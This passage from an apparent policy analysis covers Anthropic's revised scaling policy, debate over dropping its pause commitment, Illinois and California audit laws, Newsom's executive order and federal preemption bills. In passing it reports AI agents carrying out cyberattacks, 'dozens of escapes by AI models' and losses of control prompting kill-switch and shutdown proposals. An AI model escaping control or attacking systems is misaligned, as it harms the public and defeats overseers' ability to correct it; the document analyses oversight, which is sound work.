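The second publication is a Risk Report, issued every three to six months, which covers all public models and internal ones that pose significant extra risks. Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It may argue that it should go ahead despite high risk because rivals' models create much of that risk anyway. In that case it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must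 approve the report. Campos objected in 2023 to letting a developer continue on these grounds. Version 3.0 keeps the option but requires Anthropic to defend its use in public.

Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic's executives, board or Trust decide whether the omissions meet that standard. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete text, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Version 3.2 also allowed the Trust to request a review and approve the reviewers.

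Separately, a third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. This procedural audit could confirm that a Risk Report existed without judging whether the models it covered were safe.

Williams and Freund observe that the reports contain roughly what SB 53 and the EU's Code already require developers to tell officials. The main gain is therefore that the public can read them, since California keeps its summaries confidential and the EU's full reports go to the AI Office.

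### Anthropic's verdict on its own policy

In its announcement, Anthropic judged the policy a partial success. The policy had pushed the company to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. Anthropic also said that the principles behind these voluntary standards had "helped to inform" early AI policy, and named SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code.

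Anthropic benefits from being seen as the source of good law, and it did not trace any clause to its policy. But its claim of influence is modest, and SB 53's legislative findings and the Code's capability tiers support much of it. Anthropic also judges success by an easy test. It credits the policies with the duty to publish a framework, which is close to the transparency it had asked legislators for in 2024, and does not address what happened to the stop condition.

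Anthropic was more critical of two other hopes. One was that capability thresholds would create agreement about when AI becomes dangerous, but the test results turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished.

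This result is useful to legislators because a law that attaches duties to a threshold must also settle what a developer has to do while nobody can tell whether its model has crossed it. Anthropic applied the safeguards despite the uncertainty, a burden it could bear. A company would be less willing to pause for a year under the same uncertainty.

Anthropic also loosened its policy partly because, it said, governments had acted slowly, politicians had come to care more about competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level. It did not mention its own part in the politics. In 2024 it had asked California to give up the power to punish inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. One commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that political will is partly the responsibility of leading developers, who could tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable.

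### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, joined the company full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the new version the following month. He says that in 2023 scaling policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, test practices that regulation could adopt, and build agreement about the risks. By his account, a voluntary pause was never a core goal.

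He thought the testbed had worked only in part. Requirements to have something like a scaling policy make up a substantial share of the most promising laws, but in his view no government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under stated conditions. He thought this was because it is generally much easier for a law to require what developers already do than what none of them does, though he said this might not last. In his experience, policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible without unduly slowing the industry.

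This supports the claim that the policies were a prototype for law, because companies tried out published frameworks and legislators then required them. It equally supports the weak form of the critics' charge, that company practice steers the content of law. Karnofsky accepts that companies have this influence and wants to use it. He now hopes they will adopt more safeguards that do not slow them down, so that laws can later require those too.

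His account does not show that the law would otherwise have been stricter. Christiano wrote in *thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that he had mostly advocated voluntary policies where the likely alternative was "less rather than more action".

 

Karnofsky also understates how close stricter laws came to being enacted. Legislators passed SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, which both banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, so they were willing to go beyond what companies had accepted. Karnofsky's rule describes the governors better than the legislators.

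If the rule is right, withdrawing a promise matters, because a legislator who wants a stop condition can no longer point to Anthropic's. Karnofsky replied that little is lost, since he did not believe such a policy would make any leading developer pause for long on its own. He thought regulators might conclude that companies' statements about safety were empty talk, or that they could not leave the matter to companies, and he considered both conclusions mostly true.

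He also described a problem inside Anthropic that outsiders could hardly have observed. Under the old policy, if the company found that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds, it would have faced a costly pause or slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of those thresholds, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements. Anthropic dealt with this by removing the requirement to pause or slow down. A legislature could instead keep that requirement and have someone outside the company judge whether a model has crossed a threshold.

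### Whether the case for the policies depended on law

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, commented on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He quoted an earlier exchange with Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had defended scaling policies in 2023. Hubinger replied that he had only been describing what the policy's text required at the time. He said his case for scaling policies had always depended heavily on the policies becoming regulation, which he now thought "extremely unlikely to happen", and that version 3.0 relied on transparency instead.

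Hubinger's pessimism is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's announcement, which lists three sets of rules that the policies helped to inform. This is probably because he had hoped for "hard regulation", and neither American law on the list contains a stop condition. He also wrote before the break-ins of summer 2026, after which New York began to consider emergency powers to shut down an out-of-control model.

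Habryka replied that a company hasn't made a commitment if it can change it whenever it likes. He compared Anthropic to a website that promises never to share private messages, then rewrites its privacy policy and shares them. The comparison is a little harsh, because Anthropic announced the change before releasing any model that it thought the old policy forbade. Still, Karnofsky agreed that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

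Habryka's larger complaint was that the policies had diverted effort from lawmaking. He estimated that about 60% of the talent and money in AI safety had gone into plans built on if-then commitments, including the tests they required. He called such commitments "dead" and urged people to campaign for rules that take effect at once, such as liability for harm or a halt to building data centres. Karnofsky disputed this history. He said that work on testing models had begun before the idea of if-then commitments, and that most people in AI safety worked on neither. He had also seen almost no political interest in slowing AI immediately.

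Neither man had data on where the effort went, so this does not settle Wasil's similar complaint from 2023. SB 1047 does not settle the political question either, because the bill combined a document much like a scaling policy with the direct liability that Habryka favoured.

### What other developers might do

Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0 but came to view it more favourably. They thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they had already doubted that the company would ever pause. Keeping the commitment and then using the exception would, in their view, have tempted Anthropic to play down how much risk it was adding. They preferred an honest policy to one that Anthropic would not follow. They also argued that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for strict regulation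 than it was.

Their concern about other companies bears more directly on the law. Many developers modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and some might now drop their own stop conditions without publishing anything like a Risk Report instead. If they also removed those conditions from the frameworks that SB 53 makes them follow, the law would require less of them even though no legislator had voted to weaken it.

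Karnofsky hoped that others would copy version 3.0. He admitted that its text could not force a company to write a good Risk Report, and relied on outsiders to compare the reports and embarrass the companies with weaker ones.

The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which became public two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, shows that a company can also weaken a promise by the way it interprets it. Anthropic revised its policy openly, which at least let critics compare the old text with the new. OpenAI's request that summer for a stricter SB 53 fits the collective action argument better than loosening a policy does, because a legal duty would also bind OpenAI's rivals.

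### Whether any law limited the revision

SB 53 did not prevent the revision, since Anthropic published the new version and its reasons at once. The law might not have required Anthropic to do so, because the company keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. A developer can therefore make ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and put only what the law requires in the document that the state enforces. This weakens one of the main attractions of SB 53, that it could make voluntary promises binding. However, the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers more than frameworks, so it could also apply to a Risk Report.

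New York's act was not yet in force, so the only real limit came from the EU's Code, which Anthropic had signed. The Code's stop condition makes no exception for a company whose rivals are careless, although the Commission could not yet enforce it. Anthropic could delete the promise to stop from its own policy, but a similar rule still applied to the models it offers in the EU.

A commenter asked Karnofsky how the Code differed from the kind of regulation he said no government had come close to adopting. One difference is that the Code lets each developer set its own criteria for acceptable risk and choose most of its safeguards. Anthropic could try to loosen its criteria, but it would have to justify the looser ones to the AI Office.

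## Outside audits in Illinois and California

Illinois was the first state to require someone outside a company to check whether the company follows its framework. Neither SB 53 nor New York's act requires this. The Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), passed the House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously in May 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July according to Mondaq, or on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

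Most of the act follows California's SB 53, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as sharing one template. Illinois copied California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, the ten subjects a framework must cover, and the rule that lets a company change its framework and explain the change up to 30 days later. The act's deadline for incident reports and its maximum penalties match New York's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later.

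### How the Illinois audit works

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text the Senate passed, sets out the procedure. LegiScan's summary of the final bill, *IL SB0315*, lists the same main elements.

Every year, a large developer must hire a third party to audit it. The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, which must not depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models, but no state agency has to approve the choice.

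The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the section of the act that covers frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. Since that section requires a company to follow its own framework, the auditor has to check the company's conduct as well as its paperwork. The bill does not require the auditor to test a model or decide whether its risks are acceptable, so Mondaq's description of the audits as examining "model risks and mitigations" could mislead.

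The company must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor then writes a report that must cover:

- whether the company has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement
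- the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- the audit's methods, the people who carried it out, and their conflicts of interest

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Mondaq mentions only the summary as public. Officials can ask to see the report, but the bill still lets the company keep its redactions. The public and the state may therefore see much less than the auditor did.

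For example, a company's framework might promise that outside experts will spend 100 hours trying to get each new model to help with a biological weapon. If the experts stopped after 60 hours, the auditor should report a material deviation. The Attorney General could then sue the company for breaking its framework and seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. The company would face the same maximum penalty if it skipped the audit.

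But a bad report carries no penalty of its own. The company does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations or withdraw the model. Customers might have been using the model for months by the time the auditor noticed the missing 40 hours.

### Outside checks before the law

Karnofsky thought that laws mostly require what developers already do. The Illinois audit is a good test of this claim, but the result depends on what counts as an outside check.

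Outsiders had tested models for years, but developers set the terms. Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*, notes that METR reported having only "limited access" for an evaluation in 2024. An evaluator who complains too much about such limits may not get access to later models. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to a CalMatters story in the Long Beach Post.

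The Illinois duty to audit a company's own conduct extends the yearly procedural audit that Anthropic had already promised in its 2026 policy. A developer that made no such promise has to set up an audit from scratch. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog group accused OpenAI based on published documents. An auditor could have asked to see internal records of how the company had interpreted its framework before the release.

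Illinois turned one leading company's practice into a duty for every large developer. That fits Karnofsky's rule fairly well, but it fits less well with the idea that law can go no further than the industry as a whole will accept. California's legislators had dropped audits from SB 53 in 2025 to satisfy opponents, and Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* reports that audits remained contentious among some industry groups. Illinois legislators required them anyway, starting two years before the 2030 date California had considered.

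### A company policy written to fit the law

OpenAI endorsed SB 315, calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", Mondaq reports. In 2024 the company had opposed SB 1047, which also required annual audits, arguing mainly that frontier safety was a federal matter. By 2026 it described the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the beginnings of "a de facto national framework".

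The endorsement counts somewhat against Campos's prediction that companies would push for weak rules, because OpenAI supported a duty that some of the industry disliked. But unlike SB 1047, SB 315 has no rule against releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI accepted an outside check on whether it keeps its promises, but it still decides what to promise.

On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI published a voluntary Frontier Governance Framework, which Mondaq describes as expressly designed to align with the three states' requirements. In this case legislators wrote the requirements first, whereas supporters of scaling policies had expected companies to try out a practice and legislators to adopt it afterward. Similarities between OpenAI's framework and the Illinois act are therefore not evidence that the company influenced the law.

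OpenAI's new Frontier Governance Framework could also affect what an auditor checks. The company's capability thresholds are in its older Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI treats the new document as its legal framework in Illinois, the audit might not cover promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's separate compliance framework raises the same problem.

### Auditing a company against its own standard

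In the example of the 100-hour test, a less careful rival might promise ten hours and complete all ten. The rival would get a clean report, while the company that completed 60 of its 100 hours would get a bad one. A customer comparing the reports might choose the more dangerous model, and the careful company might decide to promise less the next year.

Critics therefore want the law to specify how safe a model must be. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses (2026) complains that California law sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. SB 315 sets none either. He reports that Encode AI, one of the groups behind California's frontier AI laws, asked for enforced minimum standards. An auditor cannot make up for the lack of such standards, because if a company has not stated the risk tolerance that Campos asked for, an audit can only confirm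 that the company followed its policy.

The best reply to the charge is that audits make companies' disclosures more reliable as evidence for later laws. Ziosi and colleagues argue in their Carnegie study that disclosures supply such evidence. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) similarly describes the Illinois act as a move from transparency to verification. The poor results of Responsible Care, in which chemical companies assessed their own progress, also support outside checks.

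This is a good argument for having audits, but it answers the critics only if legislators eventually use the evidence to set a standard. SB 315 gives them a regular occasion to do so, because from 2029 the state's emergency management agency must report to the legislature every year with any changes to the act that it recommends. The published audits would give the agency evidence for its recommendations, especially if they showed that several companies had met very easy targets.

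### California's two audit laws

On 9 September 2026, two months after Illinois acted, Newsom signed two laws about who may audit AI companies. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, said "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", as quoted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The headline is misleading because neither law requires developers to be audited.

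From 2029, Bauer-Kahan's law, AB 1405, will require anyone in California to register before selling or carrying out an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. Its independence rules, described in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, are more detailed than those in Illinois. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years.

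SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, adds a voluntary tier above the register. An auditor can apply to become a state-credentialed "independent verification organization". A developer that uses one gets a modest legal benefit. If someone later sues the developer over harm from its AI, the audit is relevant to its liability but not conclusive.

That benefit may persuade some companies to pay for an audit, most likely those that expect to pass, but a developer with poor safeguards can choose not to have one. The two laws matter more as preparation for compulsory audits, which would require auditors the state can trust.

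### The companies' promises and Newsom's order

Three days after Newsom signed the laws, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to having third-party evaluators work inside the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Altman was also among the industry leaders who backed Amodei's call for slower development, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

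On 18 September Newsom issued an order that asked for something very similar. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on the feasibility and likely effectiveness of four changes to the law:

- placing verification organisations onsite at every large frontier developer for periodic audits and evaluations
- independent verification of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must file
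- a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verification organisation would keep testing
- a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report, to include some losses of control

Newsom's order gives only weak evidence that the companies' promise became his proposal within a week, although the timing suggests it did. In the preamble, he mentions "company leaders" who had called on the industry to pace development and had invited stricter regulation, but he names no company and does not mention that any had promised to admit evaluators.

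The idea of compulsory audits in California also long predated Amodei's essay. SB 1047 would have required them in 2024, and SB 53 included a requirement for them for part of 2025. SB 813 had already created the verification organisations that the order was meant to place inside companies. Only the onsite element closely resembles the companies' promise, and it is specific enough to make some influence plausible. A draft of the order from before 12 September would help to show whether there was any.

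Newsom had other reasons to act. Jefferson Public Radio connects the order with growing public alarm, the summer's cyberattacks by AI agents, and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned on leaving that AI could "kill all humans". It also notes that some of the measures had been in the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

There is better evidence on whether the promises forestalled a law. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) quotes Newsom calling the lack of federal oversight alarming "especially when AI CEOs themselves are begging for regulation". He treated the companies' statements as a reason to legislate. This fits the survey experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, since only some of the industry had made the promise. But this evidence comes from only one governor, and after a summer of break-ins he might have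 ignored even a promise from the whole industry.

The same press release mentions a more radical proposal, under which outside bodies would write the companies' safety plans. The order concerns only verifying the plans against standards that a verification organisation considers adequate. This would still go further than Illinois, because a company could fail for having a poor framework, not just for failing to follow it.

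### The November recommendations

Newsom published the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. It drew on advice from four outside experts. Its first recommendation addresses the criticism that companies choose their own standards. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that "the state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards", and that companies should undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.

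According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency, the state would license verification organisations to turn its standards into tests, assess models continually, and give regulators their unredacted findings.

| | Illinois's SB 315 | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The November recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
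| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | Yes, at every stage from training onwards |
| Who approves the auditor? | Nobody | The state keeps a register and certifies volunteers | The state licenses auditors and can revoke a licence |
| Who sets the safety standard? | The developer | These laws set none | The state |

The recommendations also address the soft pressure that Saurous described. Illinois forbids companies from tying an auditor's fee to the result, but an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient. According to the Long Beach Post, the report suggests that California consider having officials assign auditors to companies. This would remove much of the pressure, though officials would have few qualified auditors to choose from. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that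 dozens of countries also want mandatory audits, so those auditors may be in great demand.

The report's emergency power is closer to a stop condition than anything in SB 53. Officials could halt a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order when the danger had passed, and the developer could challenge the order in court. Under a scaling policy, the company decides when to stop, but the policy can hold back a model because of its capabilities, before anything has gone wrong. An emergency order might come too late to do that. A separate power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors could take effect earlier.

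Newsom's office justified the plan by pointing to dozens of escapes by AI models and to the companies' push to automate AI research. It contrasted the plan with "the voluntary approach that has predominated in Washington". Two years earlier, in 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce had made the opposite argument, citing voluntary commitments made in Washington as a reason to reject SB 1047.

If California enacted the plan, it would be the clearest American case of a law going beyond the developers' policies. Newsom leaves office in January, so the decision to sign it would fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra. Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. A bill that passes in 2027 would normally take effect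 in January 2028, when the Illinois audits begin, unless two-thirds of legislators vote for an earlier date.

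## Federal preemption and the White House accord

Congress could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois by passing its own. Federal preemption differs from forestalling because it does not depend on companies' promises, but the two could work together. If Congress wrote the main parts of scaling policies into a weak national law and barred states from going further, American law would require no more of developers than they already do.

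### Attempts to bar state laws without a national standard

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that the moratorium would have displaced all state laws aimed specifically at AI and replaced them with "essentially nothing". SB 53 was still a bill and the RAISE Act was awaiting Governor Hochul's decision. No state had enacted a law modelled on scaling policies, so the moratorium's supporters could not have pointed to such laws as a sufficient standard. The moratorium would have protected developers equally, whether or not they had a scaling policy.

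In November 2025 President Trump declared that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of separate rules in fifty states (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). His executive order of 11 December targeted state laws before any such standard existed. It directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and it denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

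In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House wanted to stop states from regulating AI development, which it considered an interstate matter that affects foreign policy and national security. OpenAI had made a similar argument against SB 1047 in 2024. This argument is about who should regulate, so it applies to both strict and lax state laws, and someone could accept it even if they thought scaling policies were worthless.

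A dispute in Utah is better evidence of what the administration thought of laws based on scaling policies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, much as in SB 53. The bill also covered child safety and gave whistleblowers a right to sue. On 12 February the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

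The administration called the bill unfixable, which suggests that it objected even to writing leading developers' existing practices into law. If it had wanted to use those practices to block stricter rules, it could have offered to support a bill that required only a published plan and incident reports.

Two federal efforts against state AI laws had produced no court ruling by the end of November, so it remains unclear how far federal power extends. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, which covered AI used in decisions such as hiring. Colorado rewrote the act in May 2026, before any court had ruled. EPIC complained, according to Broadband Breakfast, that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly preempt laws like Colorado's where the two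 conflict. The Colorado case suggests that a lawsuit can put pressure on a state without a judgment, but the case had little to do with scaling policies.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have replaced state laws with a national standard. Bullock found that some of its passages came almost word for word from SB 53, so text that California had based partly on company practice had reached Congress.

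The draft would have applied to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists their main duties:

- publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, and follow it
- report safety incidents to federal and state regulators
- undergo third-party audits
- hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether the plan reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level

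The Commerce Department could have set minimum quality standards for the documents. Penalties could have reached $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

In return, states would have been unable for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office wrote that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call points out that the draft did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the draft could preempt all three. California would have lost a law requiring summaries of training data, and part of a law on watermarking AI-generated content. States would have kept their laws on the use of AI after release and general laws such as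 product liability.

The draft defined "development" broadly enough to include a company's decision, before release, about whether a model meets the safety thresholds for deployment. The draft would therefore probably have prevented states from banning the release of unreasonably dangerous models, a ban that New York's legislature had tried to enact. The duties that Trahan's office listed did not include an equivalent federal ban.

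The draft quickly drew opposition. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and president of the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn a floor set by the states into a federal ceiling. A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states predicted that technology companies would use the provision to get state measures struck down in court. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft.

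### The ceiling and the case for one standard

SB 53 set a minimum, and the states that copied it were free to require more. New York shortened the deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois added audits. If Congress had enacted SB 53's text at the start of 2026 and barred states from adding to it, Illinois could not have introduced its audits in May, and Congress would have had no state audit law to borrow from in June. A federal ceiling can therefore stop states from testing stricter rules that Congress might later want to adopt. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia argued this in December, saying states can try different approaches and give federal lawmakers examples to build on.

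Bullock, who researches AI safety law, offers a good defense of the draft. He argues that the same duties could achieve more under federal law because the Commerce Department has far more experience than any state agency in writing detailed rules. Under SB 53, xAI can comply by publishing what he calls a "barebones" framework, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. In Illinois, developers choose and pay their auditors, so he expects auditors to compete for business by causing as little trouble as possible. A federal agency could set a minimum standard for frameworks and license the auditors.

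The draft would also have given the responsible agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, $100 million a year instead of its current $15 million. State attorneys general could have helped enforce the rules, so a reluctant federal government could not have blocked enforcement alone. But the Commerce Department would still have written the rules, and Bullock notes that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety.

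Bullock concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, because its ban on state laws was too broad. He would have accepted a federal law that displaced only the three frontier laws and future ones like them. His argument about enforcement is a strong case for a federal law, but it does not require a ban on stricter state laws, because Congress could give the Commerce Department all the same powers and still let states demand more.

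The argument for a federal ceiling is that complying with different state rules is costly. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said in December that inconsistent state requirements could drive some services out of certain states and would be especially hard on smaller businesses, according to Keith. This argument is less persuasive for the frontier laws, which place their main duties on very large developers and share most of their text.

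### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into several bills. On 23 July they introduced the part on catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act. In its press release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte's office justified preemption as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the published framework and the rule that a company has 30 days to justify a change to it. Judging by its text, the bill otherwise goes well beyond the state laws. The Commerce Department would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. The break-ins of summer 2026 would probably have met that definition, but not SB 53's.

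The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to assess whether their safeguards were adequate. These are companies that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.

Suppose a model would probably bring benefits worth $50 billion but had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that cost $2 trillion. The expected loss would be $20 billion, so a verifier who compared the two figures would pass the model. Campos had asked for a limit on the risk itself. Under a limit of one in 10,000, the same model would fail, however useful it was. The bill sets a standard that the state laws lack, but a model with large enough expected benefits could meet it while remaining very dangerous.

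The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. A company that ignored an order could be fined $10 million a day. Like the emergency power proposed in California, this power might be used too late to replace a stop condition.

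The bill would bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model on these grounds in any other way. Bullock reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreigners use its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. The bill would replace such improvised measures with a procedure that a company could challenge in court.

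The ban on state laws is narrower than in the June draft but has no three-year limit. It would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. These obligations include duties to disclose information, despite the word "substantive". Section 9, which contains the ban, does not define "new", so a state might argue that it could keep enforcing older duties. However, the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the ban's targets.

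A state rule against releasing a dangerous model does not fit clearly into any of the three areas. A developer could cite another clause, which lets states regulate how people use AI as long as they impose no substantive obligations on developers over a model's training or release. But that clause limits an exception to the ban and does not itself forbid anything, so a court might uphold the state rule.

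On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would displace only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of the use of AI to build new AI models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats had won majorities in both chambers that month, so she had less need of a Republican partner.

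The table compares how four kinds of state measure would probably fare under each version. Trahan has not released the full text of hers, and no court has interpreted any of the three.

| State measure | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trahan's November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks, as in SB 53 | Barred for three years | Barred | Allowed if more protective than the federal law |
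| Yearly audits, as in SB 315 | Barred for three years | Barred | Allowed if more protective than the federal law |
| A ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Barred for three years | Unclear | Allowed |
| Lawsuits under general business law, such as California's against OpenAI | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The June draft and the July bill are the clearest cases of politicians using codified scaling policies to justify limits on state law. Much of the federal text came from the state laws, and Trahan's office argued in June that their standards "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level". This supports the weak form of the critics' claim, since company practice shaped legislation that could have stopped states from going further. It supports the strong form less, because the sponsors wanted a binding law and made it stricter than the state laws they copied.

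### What developers said and spent

In October 2024, Anthropic said that a federal law could preempt state laws. It argued that a federal law would be uniform, could draw on federal expertise in bioterrorism and cybersecurity, and would strengthen the United States in negotiations with other countries. It did not say how strict a federal law should be before it replaced a stricter state law. Anthropic had allowed eighteen months for action, and that period ended in April 2026 without a federal law.

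Between 2024 and 2026 OpenAI moved from preferring federal action over a state law to accepting the three state laws as a model for the country.

CCIA, which had opposed SB 53, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure relies on the association's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. CCIA's argument is about the cost of state laws and does not depend on what developers have promised voluntarily.

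Political spending followed similar lines. In the campaign over Alex Bores, a committee that wanted Congress to take the lead had opposed groups partly funded by Anthropic. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The group still objected to preemption in its statement on the July bill, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

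Trahan's new outline would let stricter state laws survive, so it is a useful test of why companies want a federal law. Developers that mainly want better enforcement or national expertise can still support it, but those that mainly want protection from the stricter state laws have little reason to.

### The accord of 29 September 2026

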